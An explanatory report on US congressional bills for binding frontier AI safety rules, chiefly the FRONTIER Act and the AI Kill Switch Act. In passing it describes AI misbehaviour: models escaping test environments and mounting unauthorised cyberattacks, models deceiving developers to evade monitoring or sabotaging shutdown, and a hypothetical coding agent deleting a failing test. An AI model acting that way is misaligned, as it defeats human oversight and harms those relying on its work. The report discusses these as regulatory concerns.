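# Congress and binding federal rules for frontier AI: the arguments, the bills and the bipartisan caucuses

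## How Congress makes rules for AI, and the terms of the debate

Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing over whether federal law should impose enforceable safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several states already have such laws, but the federal government relies on cooperation. It tests models when developers agree, and in September six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump.

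As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press found no consensus on which core ideas a final bill should contain or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is still in committee while one of its two lead authors rewrites it. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027.

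### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself in advance, and drafters often use the amount of computation that goes into training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the Act, a foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the training into several runs. California's frontier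 AI law, SB 53, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of its danger. It is useful because the developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and a future model might match today's best with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review the threshold at least every two years, taking such gains into account. The official could only raise the threshold, which would allow exemptions for large models that proved harmless but would not extend the rules to smaller, dangerous ones. Under an earlier bill, which Biometric Update described in October 2025, the Secretary of Energy could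 propose a new definition, and Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

Drafters usually add a test of the company's size. To be a "large frontier developer" under the FRONTIER Act, a company must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. California sets the threshold for its heavier duties at $500 million in annual revenue.

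Legislators want a separate law for frontier models mostly because of the kind of harm they hope to prevent. A discriminatory hiring tool harms one applicant at a time, while the FRONTIER Act deals with "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could do so by helping someone make a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The last two seemed speculative to many people until this year, when frontier models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A narrow law also spares ordinary businesses the cost of complying. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, told Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, that it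 focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce against a company. Much of what people in Washington call AI regulation either creates no legal duty or provides no way to enforce one.

An AI developer can post a safety policy on its website promising to test every new model for dangerous abilities. Where no law requires such a policy, the company can later weaken it, and no regulator can fine it for doing so. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a policy of this kind.

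A voluntary agreement with government goes further, because it gives outsiders access to the model. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, that let government testers evaluate models before and after public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. But a company that declines to sign breaks no law, and the terms can change with the administration. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on voluntary participation. It directs agencies to set up a framework under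 which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A reporting duty backed by fines is binding. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a bill that would require frontier developers to tell the Commerce Department about "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could enforce the penalty. California and New York have already enacted their own incident-reporting duties. But a reporting duty cannot keep a model off the market, because a developer that promptly reports an alarming incident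 has met the duty even if it goes on selling the model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. Disobeying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Under this bill, a developer could release its model unless the Secretary stepped in. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead require a government review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations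 before releasing it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

### CAISI, an office without a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration launched it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. The executive branch created the office and can reshape it without Congress's approval.

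By November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research. It was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence the test results, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more standing and perhaps more money.

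Obernolte has a bill to write CAISI into law, which the House Science Committee advanced on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the office. Either text would make the office more secure, but neither would by itself impose a binding rule on AI developers, since the guidelines CAISI would write under the draft are voluntary.

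### From draft to committee

Making a law is usually a long process, and most bills never complete it. Some sponsors begin with a discussion draft, bill text published for comment before it is introduced. Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft covers subjects ranging from federal research money to teacher training.

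When a bill is formally introduced, it gets a number and goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and each can hold hearings on the bill and amend it. Sponsors plan around these referrals. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists a referral of even this bill to Energy and Commerce and an additional one to Science, Space, and Technology.

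Three committees matter most here. House Energy and Commerce writes communications and consumer protection law, so it is the natural committee for bills that impose duties on companies. It claims the broadest jurisdiction of any authorising committee in Congress. Authorising committees write the laws behind federal programmes and rules, but not the annual spending bills. House Science, Space, and Technology oversees federal research and technology programmes, so it handles CAISI. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation covers much of what those two House committees divide between them. The Senate tends to refer a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject, so a frontier AI bill may have to go through fewer committees there.

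The chair of each committee is always a member of the majority party. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and that the chair chooses which ones get attention. A chosen bill may get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and answer members' questions. Hearings are optional, and many address a topic rather than a particular bill. For example, the theme of the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), held on 1 December, was how AI is improving American lives.

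The most important step is the markup, where committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule one unless they expect to win the vote. A bill that clears committee may still wait for a floor vote. Eleven bills that together contain most of the Great American AI Act cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, Saxena reported, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

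### Two chambers and a president

A simple majority can pass a bill on the House floor. Leaders bring up most uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee proposes terms of debate, and the House can then pass the bill by a simple majority.

The Senate works differently because its rules don't let a bare majority end debate on a bill. Senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it by prolonging debate or threatening to. Supporters can overcome a filibuster with a vote called cloture, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators and limits further debate to 30 hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majority at 56 seats, so a frontier AI bill backed by every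 Democrat would still need four Republicans to reach 60. Senators can waive these requirements by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this.

Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first has sent. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. A recent example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an energy bill awaiting the president's signature that would speed up federal permits for projects including data centres. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 20 November and the House followed on 1 December, 249 to 176. *Roll Call 332* (2026), from the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, records a vote at about the same hour to accept a Senate amendment to the Survivor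 Justice Tax Prevention Act. This appears to be the same vote. Senators had apparently put their permitting text inside an unrelated House bill, which the procedure allows. Leaders can also skip the usual committee steps if they want a bill badly enough. In Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the measure complained that it had gone through the Senate without the usual committee hearings or markup.

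After both chambers pass a bill, the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, it normally becomes law without his signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators. Trump, who has encouraged the AI industry towards "self-policing", could veto a binding rule, and its sponsors would then need many Republican votes to override him.

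### When a Congress ends

A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, even if it has cleared committee or passed one chamber. S. 5616, which had sections on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers and on penalties, expired at the end of the 2023–2024 Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and must start again in committee.

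The lame duck session is the period between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when defeated and retiring members still vote. It can be productive, as the permitting bill shows. Legislators are also trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill by the end of the year. In September, Obernolte had hoped to combine his AI bills for a floor vote in December. Since then, Trahan has outlined revisions that would, among other changes, let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version will probably not reach a committee until 2027, as a new bill.

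## What the main House bill would require of AI developers

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published two versions of their rules for frontier developers. The first is in a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), and the second is the FRONTIER Act, from July. The same four members, two from each party, backed both.

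Both versions have the same basic requirements. A developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, have outside bodies check its work, and tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft borrows heavily from the frontier laws of California and New York and from a similar Illinois measure, the only one of the three with third-party audits.

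Between June and July the authors changed most of the details:

| Provision | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same figures, but from a single incident |
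| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Licensed body audits every six months | Annual compliance audit; for the biggest developers, also a licensed body that reports at least every six months |
| Regulator | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same, and $10 million for defying an emergency order |
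| Power to suspend a model | None in the frontier sections | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

### Which developers it covers

The draft sorted developers by revenue alone. A company that trained a frontier model was subject to the rules if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and to the heavier rules if they had more than $500 million.

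The FRONTIER Act drops the $500 million threshold and has three tiers. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer", even if it has no revenue. A "large frontier developer" must also pass the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test, both measured over three years. For a "very large frontier developer", the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

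Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the spending test in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He argued that it would confine the bill to a handful of companies and spare smaller ones unnecessary paperwork. Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. Under the draft, a prosperous software company that trained one frontier model would have faced every duty, while a laboratory that spent billions of its investors' money and had few customers might have faced none. The spending test would relieve the software company. But a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large.

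The FRONTIER Act also changes the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk but keeps its numerical thresholds. The June draft covered a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act adds the risk that a model helps a person develop or release a cyber weapon. The definition is narrower in other ways, since all the harm must now come from a single incident. If a model taught 60 people to make a poison and each killed one person in a separate attack, no incident would reach the threshold. The bill also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

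### The safety plan and the release report

The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, how it tests for such capabilities, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover outside assessment, model weight security, incident response, and internal governance. The deadline for publishing it would be one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first counted as a large developer, whichever is later.

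The company can change the framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or at the same time as it releases the model. Much of the report is routine, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The important part is the result of each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and send the full version to the under secretary. The bill prohibits developers from knowingly making misleading statements in the report, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

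The report gives outsiders little chance to stop a bad release, since a developer can publish it on the same day as the model. A developer would have to publish one only if it made the model available to a third party, so a company that used a model only internally would not need to publish one.

Large developers must also register with the Commerce Department. They file an annual statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Operating without a current statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill gives the department no power to refuse a registration, so the requirement isn't a licence.

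### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft had the same 24-hour rule but allowed 15 days for the ordinary report.

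The deadline became much shorter, but changes to the list of incidents may let some go unreported. The draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", so a developer that discovered users had found a way round its safeguards might have had to report that, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The FRONTIER Act drops this item. It keeps unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, and adds two others. One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

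Neither text defines loss of control. When Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the bill, she cited an incident in that week's news in which an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems. She said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The incident would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill leaves room for a developer to argue that it had regained control within hours or had never lost the ability to switch the system off.

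Large developers must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary.

### Auditors and verifiers

Under the June draft, an independent verification organisation licensed by the government would audit whether a developer with more than $500 million in revenue was following the law and its own plan. The same organisation would also judge whether the plan was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these two jobs and narrows the scope of the second, which is harder.

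Every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant technical experience but no government licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers must also retain a licensed verification organisation. This verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It has access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and it reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier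 has seven days to state whether the response is adequate. If the verifier concludes that new capabilities have made an earlier favourable finding wrong, it must file an extra report within seven days.

Mitigation is adequate under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula for this comparison. If a verifier simply multiplied probability by damage, a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage would count as a $100 million cost, which the benefits of a widely used model could easily exceed. A more cautious verifier might give extra weight to mass deaths. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so the under secretary would largely determine how strict the test was by choosing which applicants to license.

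Developers choose and hire their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to please their clients. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The July text adds a defence for a verifier that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers good reason to put their concerns in writing. Lawsuits are less of a threat, because both versions of the bill protect verifiers from almost all suits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

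A very large developer would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the under secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on a client, or later if the company had only just reached that size. If no suitable organisation applied, the requirement would never take effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry.

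According to MeriTalk, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who wants government reviews before release, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He was speaking about outside testing in general, but his objection also applies to the private verifiers in this bill. A verifier without clearances might be unable to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons added anything to what a hostile state already knew.

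### The under secretary and the emergency power

The June draft made the director of CAISI the main regulator. The FRONTIER Act would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill does not provide for a Senate vote on the appointment. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also receive the incident reports.

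It is less clear who would pay for this. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act authorises no money, and its fees on developers cover only the cost of registration. Franklin said in June that he was seeking more funding for CAISI through the annual spending bills (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

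The biggest addition in July was the power to stop a model. Under the June draft, a verifier who thought a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk had to refer it to the Attorney General within seven days. The Attorney General could then ask a court to order the developer to comply. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

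The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which could take effect before any formal finding. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require a written finding. Courts generally could not review the case before the final order, except for constitutional claims, so a developer might have to suspend its work for up to 45 days before a judge could consider whether the order was justified.

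An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so that a developer could not escape the order by slightly retraining the same system.

Much depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A Secretary could therefore argue that any model with such a chance presents the risk now, even if no attack is near. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

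Under the bill, any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. A developer could sue if an official tried to use other means.

### A dangerous capability before release

Suppose a developer has had revenues of $9 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years, so it counts as very large. While testing an unreleased model, its staff find that the model can break into the control systems of electricity grids without human help.

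The developer must first apply its own framework. If this capability crosses one of the framework's risk thresholds and the framework requires certain safeguards before release, the developer breaks the law by releasing the model without them. When it releases the model, it must publish the report described above, including the results of its risk assessment, but it may redact details that would help an attacker.

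A developer that found a dangerous ability while testing a model would not necessarily have to tell the government straight away, because the ability alone isn't a critical safety incident under the bill. If the model had escaped from the test by using that ability, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control within 72 hours. Otherwise the government might first hear of the finding from the developer's next quarterly summary, if the company was using the model internally, or from the verifier. The verifier could raise it in a six-monthly report, in an extra report if it overturned an earlier finding, or within 72 hours as a referral to the Secretary if it judged the danger imminent. The annual auditor would check afterwards whether the company had followed its framework.

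If the developer ignored its framework, released the model and left it on the market for 30 days, that one continuing violation could cost it up to $30 million, about 1 per cent of its average annual revenue. If it also failed to publish the release report for those 30 days, the maximum would double to $60 million. If the Secretary ordered it to withdraw the model and it refused for 30 days, it could owe another $300 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

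Under the June draft, the same company would also have needed a framework, and its verifier would have checked the framework and the company's compliance every six months. The penalty for a 30-day violation would again have reached $30 million. But the draft's frontier sections would not have allowed any official to issue an emergency order.

A much smaller firm, with revenues of $40 million and AI spending of $400 million over three years, makes the same discovery. Under the FRONTIER Act it needs no framework, audit or verifier. It must publish a release report, but the only risk results it must include are those from assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", and this firm has no framework. It could apparently release the model without mentioning what its staff had found, as long as it did not mislead readers about anything the report had to cover. This gap is serious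 because the small firm's model would endanger the grid as much as the large firm's.

The small firm would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend its model. It would also face the same maximum fines. If it failed to publish a release report for 30 days, it could owe $30 million, three-quarters of what it had earned in three years. Under the June draft, the firm would have had no duties because its revenue was below $50 million a year.

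### What the developer decides for itself

Under the bill, the developer chooses the risk thresholds, the tests and, initially, the safeguards. It also decides whether the results justify a release. The bill requires the developer to describe in its framework how it makes these choices.

A company can therefore pass the annual audit by following a weak plan. Suppose its framework says only that senior managers will consider the test results before each release. The company could discover that its model can attack electricity grids, hold one meeting about it, and release the model the next day. An honest auditor would have to report that the company had complied. The audit might even encourage vague promises, since an auditor can find more fault with precise ones.

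Supporters can reply that the bill would limit what developers could write in their frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that every framework would have to meet the under secretary's minimum requirements. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was adequate. Because frameworks would be public, researchers and rival companies could point out a weak one.

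The reply is fairly persuasive for very large developers. It is weaker for middle-tier companies, whose only regular outside check is the compliance audit. Those companies depend on the under secretary's minimum requirements, which must address each topic in the bill but need not set a demanding standard for any. The section of the bill that creates the framework duty and the fines for breaching it does not mention the minimum requirements. This may be a drafting problem, which Congress could fix with one sentence.

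The FRONTIER Act would apparently let even a very large developer reject its verifier's advice. The developer must respond to the recommendations, and the verifier must give an opinion on the response, but the bill doesn't list failure to carry out a recommendation among the violations that bring a fine. The under secretary's rules must deal with circumstances "mandating corrective action", which may provide a way to make developers comply. Otherwise, the verifier could repeat its criticism in its next report, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. The verifier could also go to the Secretary if the danger were imminent. A serious risk that wasn't imminent might continue for some time.

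Outside checks also work better if staff can speak freely to the checkers. The draft would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, with remedies that included reinstatement and double back pay. The FRONTIER Act omits these protections. According to DLA Piper, the draft took text from several existing bills, including a whistleblower bill that Obernolte sponsors. Congress could still pass that bill separately, but if it passed only the FRONTIER Act, an engineer who warned a verifier about a hidden test result would get no new protection.

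### Trahan's revision

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" on the day he co-sponsored it. By November, Trahan was reworking it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that her version would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident. It would also require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with few people involved. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

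Wider incident reporting could close some of the gaps in the July text. For example, Trahan could restore the draft's item on failed safeguards or require developers to report a dangerous capability when they find it. The published account does not list the incidents she would add.

The rules on recursive self-improvement would apply to work done before any release. The FRONTIER Act already covers some of this work, since large developers must summarise the risks of internal use and verifiers must assess those risks at very large developers. But neither duty specifically addresses AI systems that design or train their successors. A developer could use an unreleased model to build a more capable one, then use that one to build another, without publishing a release report on any of them. The public could learn of this through disclosure, and auditors could check how much control the company's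 staff still had over the process.

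## Proposals to block, shut down or ban AI models

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure and audits, and lets the Commerce Department suspend a model only in an emergency. Five other proposals rely mainly on stronger powers. The mildest would keep a model off the market until its developer cooperated with government testers, and the most drastic would permanently ban a whole class of AI system. Members of Congress have formally introduced only three of the five.

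| Proposal | What triggers government action | Who decides | Evidence required | Developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Refusal to take part in testing | Energy Department runs the tests | Non-cooperation; test results are irrelevant | None in the bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | The secretary's finding that it occurred | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
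| Senate talks | A release that officials consider unsafe | Unsettled, with a role for the courts | Unsettled | Federal court |
| Khanna's plan | AI that can improve itself | New agency | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| Superintelligence ban | Enactment, for the pause; superintelligence, for the ban | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Proof beyond reasonable doubt for prison terms | Criminal courts for prison terms; otherwise unclear |

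### Testing as a condition of release

Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue. Each developer would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets only a maximum.

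The department's testers would attack the model as skilled criminals might, then send the developer a report on the risks. But the bill sets no standard that the model must meet. A developer could release its model the day after learning from the report that it had helped the testers design a weapon. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is stricter because its recommendations are generally binding.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would amount to regulation in practice, and that active regulation would certainly follow. The prediction is plausible, because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Congress would need to pass another law to adopt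 any of this. In the meantime, officials who disliked a test result might delay a release by repeatedly requesting documents, because the bill sets no deadline for their requests. The bill also has no appeal procedure, so the developer would have to rely on general administrative law.

The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A broader draft from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a title whose section headings match the bill's, so its text may survive as part of that draft.

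### Shutting down a model after an incident

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the government to be able to respond to what a model has already done. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

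The bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident occurs when a model sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour. The term also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

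This definition of loss of control could include ordinary failures. A coding agent told to repair a program might delete the test that revealed the fault, and a regulator could treat that as pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary's response must be proportionate, so one deleted test would hardly justify shutting down a service with millions of users, but the company might still have to report the deletion within 15 days.

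The bill sets no standard of proof for an emergency order. The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not have to hold a hearing first. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could apparently do so immediately, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait up to 45 days. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

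A kill switch works only on copies of the model that the company controls. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, other people can keep running the model after the company switches off its own servers. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, bases the case for urgency on "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, so the bill at least suits the systems that worry Lieu most. A sudden shutdown could also harm hospitals or power companies that depend on the model. The bill directs the secretary to consider that danger when writing the rules, along with measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

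Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session. If that fails, he will be better placed to advance it in January, when he becomes House Democratic Caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

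### Blocking a release: the Senate talks

In September a group of senators discussed letting the government stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company could use it. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were revising Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. Most public information about the new terms comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously.

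The proposal centred on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that a developer was taking these precautions. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit covers only whether a developer followed its safety plan, but under this proposal the developer might also have to show that the plan was good enough.

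Negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, Reuters reported on 11 September. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the reported terms do not specify who would have to go to court first. If the secretary could issue an order without a judge's approval, the model would stay off the market while the court considered the developer's challenge. If the secretary had to ask a judge for the order, the government would have to prove its case first, and the developer might release the model in the meantime. The proposal would also have overridden some state laws on the same risks.

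On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already posted her concerns on X, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute in the talks over how far the legislation should go.

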